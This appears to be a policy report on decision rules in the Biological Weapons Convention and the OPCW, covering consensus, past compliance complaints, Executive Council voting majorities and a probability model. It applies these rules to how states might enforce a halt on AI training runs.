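The United States has different reservations. Delegates agree that the 2027 Review Conference should set up another working group on compliance and verification, open to every party, but they disagree about what it should discuss. In February 2026 Meyer proposed repeating the 2022 phrase about possible legally binding measures. Some delegations replied that verification cannot work unless it is legally binding. In August the American delegate said that the legally binding aspect was one of her government's particular concerns.

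The United States also wanted the new group to focus on Articles I and II of the treaty, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), many others wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, and some would include Article X, which promises peaceful cooperation. Much the same disagreement divided the protocol negotiators in the 1990s. The August session settled most of the list of topics by borrowing language from Article I, but left the question of legal force open.

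A successful report would therefore produce another round of talks about verification, with no promise that they would lead to binding rules. That is very little to show for 25 years of diplomacy, though it is an improvement on 2002, when the United States would not discuss verification in a multilateral setting.

#### Would the new bodies need consensus too?

Meyer told delegates in August that the two most contentious matters were consensus decision-making and the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties. He set both aside so that work on the rest could continue.

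The first dispute is about the bodies that the report would create. If they must also act by consensus, a state that allows a new body to exist can still prevent it from doing much. At the February session, some delegations wanted the planned scientific mechanism to issue consensus reports, though many of them accepted that a report could set out the experts' differing views. Meyer and some others distinguished scientific judgements from political ones. Another proposal would save time by letting states create temporary expert groups through a written silence procedure, under which a proposal goes ahead unless somebody objects, so a single objection could still block a group.

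States also disagree about annual meetings. Some want the yearly meeting to oversee the new bodies and make decisions about them, while others would leave such decisions to the Review Conference. If they were left to the Review Conference and it failed to agree, the work could stall for five years. Meyer has warned that, without interim arrangements, states might adopt his group's recommendations in 2027 and have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032 to carry them out.

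Even if the Working Group adopts a report at its last session in December 2026, the Review Conference must still approve the recommendations in 2027. Bencini told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would serve them better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks.

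The group could well succeed, because negotiators often settle their worst disputes just before a deadline. But it has taken almost four years to get this far, and it is deciding only which discussions and advisory bodies should come next.

### The same rule and autonomous weapons

The conference on conventional weapons in November 2026 ended similarly, with two more years of talks. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for negotiations to begin in 2026. The conference did not commit to binding rules, according to the AP report published by WFTV (2026).

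Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries are among the leading developers of these weapons and want more freedom to build them. So the states that would have to change their behaviour most could also decide how strong the text could be.

The result kept both countries in the talks, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had only agreed to discuss the subject for a fourteenth year. Meyer, who represented Brazil there as well, said that diplomats were very slow and that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

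A vote could not have made Russia or the United States join a treaty, but it could have started negotiations in 2026.

### Is consensus worth the price?

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps powerful countries involved. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001 and then opposed verification talks, but it remained a party to the treaty and joined the agreements of 2006 and 2022. Nobody can know whether it would have left after losing a vote, but powerful governments have good reason to prefer meetings where others cannot outvote them.

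Supporters also argue that states are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted, which matters in a treaty without inspectors. The evidence for this is mixed. The preparatory committee for the 2016 conference requested a background document on states' compliance with the treaty, but according to Revill and colleagues, only 29 of the 177 parties contributed to it. A government may let a decision through because objecting would be awkward, and then do nothing to carry it out.

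Consensus also benefits small countries, because their objections count as much as those of a great power. In practice they may not be able to make full use of this veto, because text can be written in meetings they don't attend. In August 2026 Meyer divided the remaining disputes among informal groups that met in parallel, and some delegations told Guthrie that they did not have enough people to follow them all.

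The drawbacks of consensus are easier to see. A single government can keep a subject off the agenda for years, as the United States did with verification. It can also hold up a meeting over a dispute unrelated to the treaty, a risk that Revill and colleagues advise organisers to plan for. Negotiators also weaken proposals before anyone formally blocks them. India noted in August that contributions to the planned fund for scientific cooperation were originally to be mandatory for all members, but had become voluntary in the search for consensus.

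Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on what the meeting is deciding. States would gain little from voting in negotiations on new legal obligations, such as those in the protocol.

But several of the later deadlocks did not involve new legal obligations. In 2016 states could not agree on a programme of meetings, and in the years that followed they could not agree on what to record from expert discussions. A two-thirds vote could have settled either question without requiring any country to admit an inspector or change its laws. The outvoted states might have complained or withheld money, but it seems unlikely that many would have left the treaty over a summary of an expert meeting. BWC states have probably been too cautious about using Rule 28 for such decisions.

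Delegates reach consensus by trading concessions until each of them can tolerate the result. They can compromise on who pays for a fund or which words describe its purpose. To find that an AI halt condition has been met, they would have to agree that a model has reached a defined level of weapons uplift, which isn't something they can sensibly compromise on. The country whose developer had to stop would also have the strongest reason to object.

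## What happens when one state accuses another under the BWC?

Twice, a party to the BWC has accused another of breaking the treaty and called a meeting of the members to consider the charge. Cuba did so in 1997, claiming that an American plane had spread a crop pest, and Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. The members did not agree at either meeting on whether the accusation was true.

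These two cases are the treaty's nearest precedents for a dispute over an AI halt condition, because the members had to judge a contested fact and the accused state had a say in the result. The members failed to settle either case partly because they needed consensus, but also because both accusations were weak and nobody sent investigators to collect independent evidence.

### How a complaint proceeds

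The parties to the BWC promise in Article V to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty. The 1980 Review Conference agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting open to all the others, and the 1986 and 1991 conferences worked out the details of the procedure (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Background information document*, 2018).

A state that wants a meeting applies to the depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which handle the treaty's formal paperwork. They must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to arrange the formal one, which must open within 60 days of the request, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an article by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. The accused state must respond. The formal meeting can request specialised help through the UN. It has no deadline for reaching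 a conclusion.

All the parties present at a consultative meeting decide on its outcome. In practice they have sought consensus, but the 1991 conference provided that its own rules of procedure would apply if they could not reach it. The meeting can therefore hold a two-thirds vote under Rule 28, after the usual 48-hour delay.

Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach can also complain to the UN Security Council, which, unlike a BWC meeting, can make decisions that bind all UN members. The complaint should include all possible evidence. The Council then decides whether to investigate, and BWC parties have promised to cooperate if it does. A resolution to investigate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

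The parties can still judge a case themselves after a state complains to the Security Council. According to the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), they keep the right to consider alleged breaches jointly and make "appropriate decisions". They have never used this right to find a state in breach.

### Cuba's crop pest

On 21 October 1996 an American anti-drug plane crossed Cuba, with permission, on its way to Colombia. In December authorities in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that eats crops, and Cuba soon accused the United States of releasing it from the plane.

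Cuba's case rested mainly on the timing and on the fact that the plane had released something over the island. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and used a smoke generator to mark his position. In an account that The Militant republished, Cuba also said that a Cuban laboratory had identified the insect as new to the country. American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the plane carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel. An entomologist at the University of California, Davis, told the newspaper that the pest was already widespread in the Caribbean and Central America, so it could have reached Cuba on its own.

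States also disagreed about whether the BWC covered an attack with insects. The treaty plainly covers microbes and toxins, but its text does not mention infestation. The states that doubted the treaty applied, including the United States, could have tried to block the meeting, but they agreed to hear Cuba without settling the legal question.

The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August 1997 under the British ambassador Ian Soutar. Cuba and the United States presented their cases on the first day, and Cuba asked the members to set up an investigation. The United States objected that it had already answered the charge, and the members took no action on the request. According to a news report republished by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar said that the flight and the infestation had both happened but that the members could not establish that the flight had caused the infestation.

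Members disagreed about whether they had finished. The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some thought they needed more time to resolve the matter, while others thought that holding the meeting had satisfied the duty to consult. They compromised by inviting any state to send a written assessment. Soutar would then consult six vice-chairs, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, and report by the end of the year.

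Twelve states sent submissions, according to The Trench, but the Miami Herald counted only ten reviewing states. The Herald reported that eight Western states found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam could not draw definite conclusions.

Soutar wrote to all the parties on 15 December that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He cited the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, among other reasons. Some of that time had passed during the procedure itself, which had taken five and a half months from Cuba's request.

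A panel free to decide by majority would probably have rejected Cuba's accusation as unproven, so the inconclusive letter was more favorable to Cuba than the assessments were. But the panel would still have had to rely on what the two governments and their experts told it. Cuba did not ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and did not press the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not have spread insects. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis, which might have shown where the insects came from.

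Zanders thinks the meeting managed the conflict well, because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree and let the matter rest. It did much less to establish what had happened. Outsiders also have little evidence to judge by, since the consultation's substantive report was never made public, according to Think Global Health. Soutar concluded that the treaty needed an effective protocol as soon as possible, but negotiations on one collapsed four years later.

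### Russia's complaint about Ukraine's laboratories

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. It raised the subject in the Security Council three times between March and May. Each time, UN officials replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. On 29 June Russia asked for a consultative meeting.

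The BWC allows research on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, so Russia had to show the purpose of the laboratories' work, not just that they kept such microbes. It circulated dossiers of more than 200 pages. Zanders points out that many of the supposedly secret documents in them had been public for years, and that the United States and Ukraine had described the projects to other BWC parties. Russia also cited the destruction of pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories after the invasion as evidence of a cover-up. Ukrainian scientists had destroyed them on the World Health Organization's advice, to avoid an accidental release during the war.

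The members met in private from 5 to 9 September, after a brief opening session in August. Russia presented its case, Ukraine and the United States replied over two days, and 42 states then made statements, some of them on behalf of groups. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome". The 89 participating parties, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, adopted that report by consensus. The report also repeats, almost word for word, the 1997 report's statement that the consultation had fully followed the agreed procedure.

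The members were much less evenly divided than this wording suggests. No other state formally accused Ukraine or the United States, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. Eight gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many rejected its allegations. But the members agreed on no finding, so the accused states had to claim victory themselves. US State Department spokesman Price (2022) claimed in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* that the American delegation had exposed Russian disinformation.

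The members could have tried to settle the matter by vote, since they had adopted the Review Conference's rules for the meeting. A text rejecting the accusation would have needed two-thirds of the votes cast, including votes from at least 45 of the 89 participants. By the Bulletin's figures, Russia's opponents would easily have had two-thirds but might have struggled to reach 45. They would also have had to act quickly, because the national statements ended only two days before the meeting closed. A vote could have put the majority's judgement on the official record, though it would hardly have persuaded Russia.

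#### The vote in the Security Council

On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI. It attached a draft resolution that would have created a commission to investigate the allegations and report by 30 November, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. According to the United Nations, the results would also have gone to the BWC's Review Conference, which was about to open.

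On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten Council members abstained. The New Daily's *UN denies Russian bid for bioweapons probe* (2022) reported that the resolution failed because it received only two of the nine votes it needed. According to Lentzos in *Biological weapon allegations*, the Council's members had not found Russia's evidence convincing.

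Even if all ten abstaining states had voted yes, giving the resolution twelve votes, it would have failed because three permanent members opposed it, including the United States, one of the accused. Russia could have vetoed any resolution that rejected its complaint, so the Council could not have ruled for either side unless the other chose not to use its veto.

Both complaints moved through the early stages roughly on schedule:

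| Step | Cuba's complaint | Russia's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a meeting | 30 June 1997 | 29 June 2022 |
| Informal meeting | 31 July (day 31) | 27 July (day 28) |
| Formal meeting opens | 25 August (day 56) | 26 August (day 58) |
| Formal meeting closes | 27 August (day 58) | 9 September (day 72) |
| Last step | Chair's letter, 15 December (day 168) | Security Council vote, 2 November (day 126) |
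| Result | No definitive conclusion | No investigation |

Waiting up to 60 days for a meeting to open could use up most of the time available to decide whether an AI halt condition has been met. The Security Council voted nine days after receiving Russia's complaint, but only on whether to start an investigation.

### Investigating without a vote

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack without a vote by BWC states. The General Assembly requested such investigations in 1987 and the Security Council encouraged them in 1988, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *Key Documents for the Secretary-General's Mechanism*.

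Any UN member can report a possible attack. According to UNODA, the Secretary-General can then send a fact-finding team to the site and report the results to every UN member. Governments nominate the experts and laboratories in advance. The OPCW now handles most chemical cases, but this is the only international mechanism of its kind for biological weapons.

It avoids the main weakness of the consultative meeting, because the accused state cannot stop an investigation by withholding its agreement to a text. But that state can still keep investigators out of its territory. Zanders gives the example of a laboratory in a Russian-controlled part of Ukraine. A UN team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter it, even if Russia had wanted the team there.

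The mechanism also covers only the alleged use of weapons. Cuba could have asked for an investigation because it claimed to have been attacked, but Russia's complaint was about laboratory work. UNODA says the mechanism is not preventative or linked to the BWC. An AI halt condition is meant to work before anyone uses a weapon, so states would have to give the Secretary-General a different mandate to send a team to examine a training run.

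There is no standing team of investigators either. Experts on the roster must keep up their skills between missions, and UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists recent courses on managing a biological crime scene and transporting dangerous samples. People investigating AI training would need different skills, but they too would need them before a dispute began.

Even a successful investigation would only produce a report on the facts, and governments would still have to decide whether those facts amounted to a breach and how to respond. The report would at least give them independent evidence, which they lacked in both 1997 and 2022.

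### False accusations and true ones

When the accuser and the accused can both veto a meeting's conclusions, the meeting will usually just record that they disagree. This frustrates a state with a good case, but it also stops a false accusation from becoming an official finding.

Governments sometimes make false accusations, and these can attract a lot of support. In the early 1980s, in the "Yellow Rain" affair, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. According to *The Yellow Rain Affair*, the investigation behind the charge relied on poor interviews and laboratory work, lacked independent review and withheld contrary evidence. The allegations proved unsustainable, but the US government never withdrew them. If BWC states had voted on the charge at the time, American allies might well have helped turn it into a finding.

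Consensus also protects states that violate the treaty. In 1991 the Third Review Conference expressed concern that some parties considered compliance with the treaty open to "grave doubt in certain cases". The conference's *Final Document* (1992) does not name the states they doubted. The Soviet Union, which joined the consensus on that text, was running a large secret biological weapons programme at the time.

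Cuba and the United States could leave their dispute unresolved because no urgent decision depended on the answer. In the AI test case, the developer's home state would only need to withhold its agreement until the training run finished to prevent a halt. If the rule stopped training by default, any member could delay a competitor's model by refusing to agree.

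## How does the OPCW Executive Council vote, and how many states can block it?

An accused state can't block the OPCW's Executive Council alone. On matters of substance, 28 of the 41 members must vote yes, so an opponent needs 13 other members to withhold their support. An abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote.

The Council can also act much faster than BWC states can arrange a consultative meeting. Its rules allow a vote three days after the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, calls a meeting. Collecting 28 votes is harder, because governments tend to side with their allies and many others would rather abstain.

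### The majorities

The CWC sets the majorities for ordinary decisions, and the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) repeat them alongside some special majorities. Each majority is a share of all 41 members, however many attend.

| Decision | Votes needed | Members who can prevent it by not voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| A matter of substance | 28 | 14 |
| A question of procedure, such as closing a debate | 21 | 21 |
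| Extra assistance to a state facing chemical weapons | 21 | 21 |
| Reconsidering a proposal within four months of a vote on it | 28 | 14 |
| Stopping a challenge inspection | 31 | 11, or fewer if the states involved sit on the Council |

If members disagree about whether a question is procedural or substantive, the Council must treat it as substantive unless 28 members decide otherwise. This rule helps anyone who wants to obstruct. Suppose 25 members want to ask outside experts for advice and regard this as a procedural step, which would need only 21 votes. If an opponent insists that it is a matter of substance, the 25 have too few votes to adopt the proposal or overrule the objection.

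The rules list some questions as procedural, including limits on speeches and motions to close or adjourn a debate. Any member can move to close the debate at any time, only two members may speak against the motion, and the Council votes on it immediately, so opponents can't block a proposal by prolonging the debate. But a simple majority of 21 members can also adjourn the debate, which lets them put off a decision on a proposal they don't want to reject openly.

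A member can also challenge the Council's competence to adopt a proposal, and the Council must vote on that challenge before it votes on the proposal. A state accused over an AI model would have reason to raise such a challenge, unless the parties had already given the Council authority over AI.

### Who gets to vote

The rules do not stop an accused member, or its accuser, from taking part in an ordinary vote. A chair who feels unable to preside over a particular question can hand over to a vice-chair, but the chair's country keeps its vote. In the AI test case, the developer's home state could therefore vote if it had a seat on the Council. Its vote would matter less than under consensus, because blocking a finding takes 14 members.

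A member loses its vote if it owes the OPCW at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years, but the Conference can let it vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. The Council's majorities are shares of all its members, so a member that had lost its vote would presumably still count as one of the 41. A proposal would then still need 28 votes, but fewer countries could cast them.

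A state can lose its rights for other reasons too. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, and the Council restored them by consensus in July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*.

An accused state may also have no seat on the Council. Each regional group normally agrees on its candidates, and the Conference elects them without a ballot. If a group can't agree, the Conference fills the disputed seats by secret ballot, under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013). Russia lost its seat in such a ballot in 2023, when it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that a state that uses banned chemicals as a weapon cannot oversee the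 treaty (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat on OPCW*).

Elections can therefore partly replace a rule against states judging their own cases, but they are imprecise. A state that loses an election cannot vote on any subject until it wins a seat again, and an accused state that faces no rivals in its region keeps its vote on everything, including its own case.

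### The Conference ignores abstentions

If the chair cannot bring the Conference to consensus within 24 hours, a decision on a matter of substance needs a yes vote from two-thirds of the members present and voting. A majority of all members, 97, must attend, but only yes and no votes count toward the two-thirds.

If all 193 members voted, a proposal would need 129 votes and 65 states could block it. In practice both numbers are much smaller. The Conference adopted its 2021 decision to suspend Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*. The yes votes were 85 per cent of those that counted, though they came from fewer than half of the OPCW's members. If the Council's 41 members had divided in the same proportions, about 26 would have voted yes and the proposal would have failed.

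A proposal in the Council also fails if it receives 27 votes in favour, none against and 14 abstentions. The same result would count as unanimous support under the Conference's voting rules.

This difference could easily decide an AI case. Many governments have little expertise in evaluating advanced models, and people could often honestly disagree about the evidence. A government that did not trust its own judgement, or did not want to offend the United States or China, would naturally abstain. Its abstention would help the accused state in the Council, whereas in the Conference it would leave the decision to others.

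Counting abstentions as opposition protects a country from an adverse finding that only a few others support, which matters because a false alarm about an AI model would be expensive. But the rule makes sense only if a failure to decide is harmless. If training continues until the Council makes a finding, an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it continue.

### The vote to stop an inspection

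The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators reversed the vote for challenge inspections, the treaty's strongest means of investigating a suspected breach, so that the Council votes to stop an inspection rather than to approve one. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party request an inspection of any facility or location in another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

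The accuser sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that it contains the required information and starts preparing the inspection. The inspected state must receive the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

The Council has to meet within 12 hours of receiving the request, and it can stop the inspection only within that time. Stopping it requires at least 31 members, three-quarters of the total, to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. If fewer agree, or the 12 hours run out first, the inspection goes ahead.

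In this case the treaty does exclude the two states involved from the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, but on a plain reading the inspection's opponents still need 31 votes to stop it. Nine abstentions would then be enough to allow the inspection to go ahead.

An accusing state needs much less support in the OPCW Executive Council than it would have needed under the draft BWC protocol, which would have required a majority to approve an investigation of a suspect facility. A similar rule would be even easier to design for AI. A state could request an inspection of a training run, and inspectors would go unless a large majority considered the request absurd.

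But the reversed vote covers only the decision to send inspectors. After they report, the Council reviews whether a breach has occurred, and both the accuser and the accused can take part. The CWC does not set a special majority for this stage, so a finding needs the usual 28 votes. This means 14 abstentions would prevent a finding, even though nine might be enough to get inspectors into a laboratory.

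#### Why has nobody used it?

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Some states had suspected violations without requesting one. In the treaty's first five years, for example, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

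Governments have several possible reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser has to provide the information behind its concern, which may come from secret intelligence, and it could be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. If the request looks like an abuse of the procedure, the Council must also consider whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. Governments have preferred to ask the Secretariat for less formal missions, which it has carried out in countries including Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

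Nobody knows whether the Council could meet and decide within 12 hours. The practical arrangements for inspections are also incomplete, and 12 hours' notice is of little use if inspectors have to wait for visas. In May 2025, 20 members had given the Secretariat incomplete information about visas for inspectors, or none, and 51 had not said where inspectors should enter the country.

States do use a milder procedure in the same article. A party can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another party, and no vote is needed. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, the other state has ten days to answer, and the Council then has another 24 hours to pass the answer on. The party that asked should have a reply within about 12 days.

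France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a request of this kind on 5 March 2026, and Russia answered on 13 March. France wrote to the OPCW about the exchange again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

A dissatisfied accuser can request further clarification, and the Council may then ask the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. The accuser can then ask for a special session of the Council, which may recommend measures to resolve the dispute. A similar procedure could be useful early in an AI case, because it would make the developer's home state explain itself within days. If the explanation were unconvincing, the Council would still need 28 votes to make a finding.

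### From notice to vote in three days

The Council meets if its chair, any of its members or the Director-General asks it to. A state without a seat can also call a meeting if it wants the Council to help clarify a concern about another state's compliance. The Director-General must give members at least 72 hours' notice, and the sponsors of a proposal must generally circulate it by the day before the meeting.

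If the Director-General sent the notice at noon on Monday, the Council could meet at noon on Thursday, as long as members received the draft by Wednesday. It could vote the same day, because its rules do not impose the 24-hour delay that applies in the Conference.

The Council could act even faster at an already scheduled meeting, which needs no further notice. It can add an item to its agenda during most meetings, so sponsors could circulate a draft one day and put it to a vote the next.

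Cost could delay a vote, because the Council can't vote on a proposal with financial implications until the Director-General has reported on them. A finding based on existing evidence might cost the OPCW nothing, but sending a team of specialists to a data centre would cost money.

The Conference needs more time because the Director-General must give at least 21 days' notice of a special session. The session must open within 30 days of a request from the Council, or from one member supported by a third of the membership. With the 24-hour deferral, a contested decision would take at least 22 days from the notice.

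Both timetables would be short enough for an AI halt condition, which requires a decision within weeks, or a few months at most. But they are legal minimums. Delegates would also need evidence to consider and instructions from their governments, and the rules set no deadline for the Council to decide on an ordinary proposal.

### Trying again after a failed vote

Once the Council has adopted or rejected a proposal, it can't reconsider that proposal for four months unless 28 members agree. A decision on whether an AI halt condition has been met couldn't reasonably wait that long, so the rule looks like a serious obstacle for sponsors who lose narrowly.

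In practice, the rule on reopening a question may make a proposal little harder to adopt. Suppose a proposal fails with 27 votes, and new test results then persuade one more member. The 28 supporters can reopen the question and adopt the proposal at the same meeting. The rule mainly stops sponsors from calling repeated votes to wear down members who abstained. It could still block a proposal if a member supported it but thought it improper to reopen a settled question, so sponsors would be wise to count their votes carefully before the first attempt.

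The rule also applies to proposals the Council has adopted. If the Council found that an AI halt condition had been met, the developer's home state would need the support of 28 members to reopen the question within four months. This would make the halt more stable but a false alarm harder to correct.

### A simple model

The decision rule and the size of the body strongly affect whether a proposal passes. If each of the BWC's 189 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹⁸⁹, or about 15 per cent.

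In the Council, if each of the 41 members votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of reaching 28 votes is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 28, 29 and so on up to 41:

P = Σ C(41, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁴¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 28 to 41

Here C(41, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 41.

| Body and rule | Chance that each state agrees | Chance of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 189 states, consensus | 99% | 15.0% |
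| 137 states, consensus | 99% | 25.2% |
| 41 states, consensus | 99% | 66.2% |
| 41 states, 28 votes needed | 70% | 66.5% |
| 41 states, 28 votes needed | 60% | 17.8% |

The second row uses the number of delegations at the BWC's 2022 Review Conference, since states that stay away can't object.

Some of the Council's advantage comes from its small size. If each of its 41 members were 99 per cent likely to accept, even a consensus rule would succeed about two times in three. But the Council's voting rule can achieve the same success rate when each member is only 70 per cent likely to vote yes, whereas a consensus rule would then succeed less than once in two million attempts.

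The Council's chances of approving a proposal fall sharply when support drops below two-thirds. At 70 per cent support, the average number of yes votes is just above 28, and the proposal usually passes. At 60 per cent, the average is between 24 and 25, and the proposal fails more than four times in five. Voting therefore helps most when a proposal has broad support and a few determined opponents, and it would help much less with an AI finding that divided governments more evenly.

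### How allies change the odds

In the model, each government votes at random and independently of the others, but real governments consult their allies and often vote with them. The Trench compared the 2021 vote on Syria with an earlier one in 2018. Of the 29 members of the Western group, 28 voted yes both times, and Eastern European states cast 18 yes votes each time. The article attributes this steadiness to coordination by the European Union. Russia, China and some of their partners cast most of the consistent no votes.

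Other states were harder to predict. A third of the OPCW's members changed position between the two votes, if absence counts as a position. Only two went from no to yes, and none went from yes to no. Most changes were to or from abstention or absence, both of which would count as opposition in the Council.

Suppose that 14 Council members always vote together, and that this bloc and each of the other 27 members independently vote yes with a probability of 60 per cent. If the bloc does not vote yes, the proposal fails because it can get at most 27 votes. If the bloc votes yes, the proposal needs 14 of the other 27 votes, which it gets about 86 per cent of the time. The proposal's chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.86, or about 51 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if all 41 members vote independently.

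Blocs can therefore make a decision either more or less likely. But the result then depends mainly on what one bloc wants, and in a dispute between rival powers everyone may know in advance what that is. If the accused state belongs to that bloc, the chance of a finding against it could be close to zero.

Assuming that each BWC state independently has a one per cent chance of objecting is also unrealistic. Most states will accept almost any reasonable text, while a few, such as Russia and Iran in the current talks, object repeatedly. The chance of consensus therefore depends far more on the least willing state than on the average one. If 188 states were certain to accept a text and one was as likely as not to refuse, the chance of consensus would be 50 per cent.

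#### Who could assemble 14 seats?

No regional group has enough seats to block the Council alone. Any two groups could do so together, except Eastern Europe and Latin America, which have at most 13 seats between them. The Western, Eastern European and Latin American groups have at most 23 seats in total, so even if they all agreed, they would need at least five votes from African or Asian members to adopt anything.

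Alliances also include countries from different regions. After the November 2026 election, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military and political interests would hold more than a third of the Council's seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). He seems to have meant NATO. More than a third of 41 seats is at least 14, the minimum needed to block a decision.

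Tarabrin's figure is plausible, although he had just lost the election and TASS is a Russian state news agency. Of the 41 countries on the OPCW's list of Council members for 2024–25, 13 belonged to NATO. Poland and Estonia, both NATO members, will now join Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine in the Eastern European seats. The Asian group wants more seats on the Council, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*, and getting them could change these numbers again.

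If the Council had to decide whether an American AI model had met a halt condition, the United States might be able to block the finding with the votes of its NATO allies alone, though some of them might fear the model more than a quarrel with Washington. China has no comparable alliance on the Council and would have to look for support more widely. It would need only 13 other governments, and any that stayed out of the dispute would count toward that number.

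## What has the OPCW decided by vote, and how long did it take?

OPCW members have voted to condemn Syria for chemical attacks and to suspend some of its rights, both times over Russian and Chinese opposition. In the best-documented case, the suspension came just over four years after the first attack. About three of those years passed before investigators reported who was responsible, while the votes took a day or two.

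The Council's decisions against Syria barely passed, with 28 votes in 2016, exactly the number required, and 29 in 2020. Syria was also a fairly weak state with no seat on the Council. The Council has made no comparable finding against Russia, which is a better guide to how a country with a leading AI developer would fare because it is more powerful.

### The decisions

The table lists the main contested votes, along with three consensus decisions on Syria.

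| Date | Body | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2013 | Council | Plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons | Consensus |
| 23 November 2015 | Council | Grave concern about new chemical attacks in Syria | Consensus |
| 11 November 2016 | Council | Condemnation of Syria and Islamic State for chemical attacks | Adopted 28–4, 9 abstentions |
| 4 April 2018 | Council | Russian proposal for a joint inquiry with Britain into the Salisbury poisoning | Rejected 6–15, 17 abstentions |
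| 27 June 2018 | Conference | Order to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria | Adopted 82–24, 27 abstentions |
| 9 July 2020 | Council | Condemnation of Syria, with a 90-day deadline | Adopted 29–3, 9 abstentions |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference | Suspension of some of Syria's rights | Adopted 87–15, 34 abstentions |
| 9 July 2026 | Council | Restoration of Syria's rights | Consensus |

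### Agreement without blame

The Council acted fastest in 2013. On 21 August, a chemical attack on the Ghouta area near Damascus killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Sio (2026), in *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The Council adopted a destruction plan on 27 September, 37 days after the attack, and the UN Security Council backed it the same day in Resolution 2118. The CWC did not bind Syria until 14 October, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*.

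The Council could move this quickly because the main opponents had already settled the matter elsewhere. Syria had agreed to give up its weapons, and its ally Russia had helped to write the plan. The Council also didn't have to decide who had carried out the attack. An AI halt that the United States and China had already agreed on could presumably pass just as fast, but the Council would then have no dispute to settle.

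Attacks continued after Syria had handed over the weapons it declared. In November 2015 the Council adopted another decision by consensus, expressing grave concern that OPCW fact-finders had confirmed new attacks, according to OPCW (2015). Its members also wanted those responsible held to account. Russia could accept this because the fact-finders had no authority to name a culprit. The consensus ended a year later, when the Council considered a text that did name one.

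### Exactly 28 votes

In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN–OPCW team with authority to identify perpetrators. It blamed both Syrian forces and Islamic State for chemical attacks, and the OPCW Executive Council had to decide how to respond.

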